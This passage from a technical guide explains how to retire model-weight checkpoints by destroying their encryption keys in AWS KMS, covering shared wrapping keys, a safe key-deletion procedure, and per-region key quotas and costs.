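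Destroying a root key is more reliable than destroying a checkpoint key, because a root key never leaves the key service. Once the service has destroyed it, nobody can unwrap the keys under it. A checkpoint key under a shared root key is stored outside the service in wrapped form, so to destroy it the developer has to delete every wrapped copy, including those in backups. Someone who copied the key record before the deletion and later gets permission to use the root key can still read the checkpoint. This is another reason to keep the 1,000 wrapped checkpoint keys in one small database with few backups instead of beside the weights.

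A developer can't retire one checkpoint this way if its wrapping key also protects other checkpoints. If one wrapping key covered all 50 million tensor keys, destroying it would make all 1,000 checkpoints unreadable. To retire just one, the developer would have to re-wrap the 49.95 million tensor keys of the other 999 under a new key, replace their records in three regions and then destroy the old key. Iceberg's wrapping keys have the same limitation, because each can protect up to two years of snapshots.

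Data shared between checkpoints causes a similar problem. If the developer stores checkpoint 41,000 only as differences from checkpoint 40,000, destroying the key to checkpoint 40,000 makes both unusable.

The risk that comes with this method is accidental key loss, because no backup of the encrypted files helps if the developer destroys the wrong key. A developer using AWS can reduce the risk as follows:

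1. Check the records for anything that still depends on the key, including checkpoints stored as differences.
2. Disable the root key in every region and wait to see whether any loader fails. If one does, enable the key again.
3. Schedule the key for deletion. AWS lets customers cancel a scheduled deletion.
4. Remove any data keys and wrapping keys for the checkpoint that remain in caches or on other machines.
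5. Delete the encrypted files to free the storage.

Deleting a multi-Region key in one region isn't enough, because a related key in another region has the same key material. Destroying keys also has no effect on decrypted weights in a replica's memory or on data keys that an attacker has already copied.

### How many root keys can a developer create?

Besides the default limit of 100,000 root keys per account in each region, AWS limits how fast an account can create them, by default to five per second. For the example's 1,000 checkpoints, that works out as follows:

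| One root key for each | Root keys in each region | Share of the default limit | Time to create them all | Time for each save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 1,000 | 1% | 3 min 20 s | 0.2 s |
| Shard | 500,000 | 500% | 28 hours | 1 min 40 s |
| File | 2 million | 2,000% | 4.6 days | 6 min 40 s |
| Tensor | 50 million | 50,000% | 116 days | 2 h 47 min |

One root key per checkpoint fits easily within the limit, which leaves room for 100 training runs of this size. The root keys for each run would cost $1,000 a month in each region. One root key per file would exceed the limit, and even if the limit were higher, 2 million root keys would cost $2 million a month in each region. AWS counts only root keys toward the limit, not data keys or wrapping keys that the developer stores itself.

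AWS counts each replication as two creation requests in the destination region, so adding 1,000 replicas there takes 6 minutes 40 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 20 seconds for 1,000 unreplicated keys. Each replica also counts towards its own region's limit of 100,000 keys. Disabled keys and keys awaiting deletion count too, so retiring many checkpoints at once doesn't immediately free capacity for new keys.

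A developer may not need a root key for every checkpoint if it knows how long it will keep each one. Suppose it plans to keep every tenth checkpoint permanently and the other 900 only until the project ends. It could wrap the permanent checkpoints' keys under one root key and the rest under another, then destroy the second root key when the project ends. If one of the 900 proved worth keeping, the developer could re-wrap its checkpoint key under the permanent root key before then. That takes two requests in each region and leaves the weights unchanged. But the developer couldn't reliably retire a single checkpoint early, because the others in its group would still need the root key.
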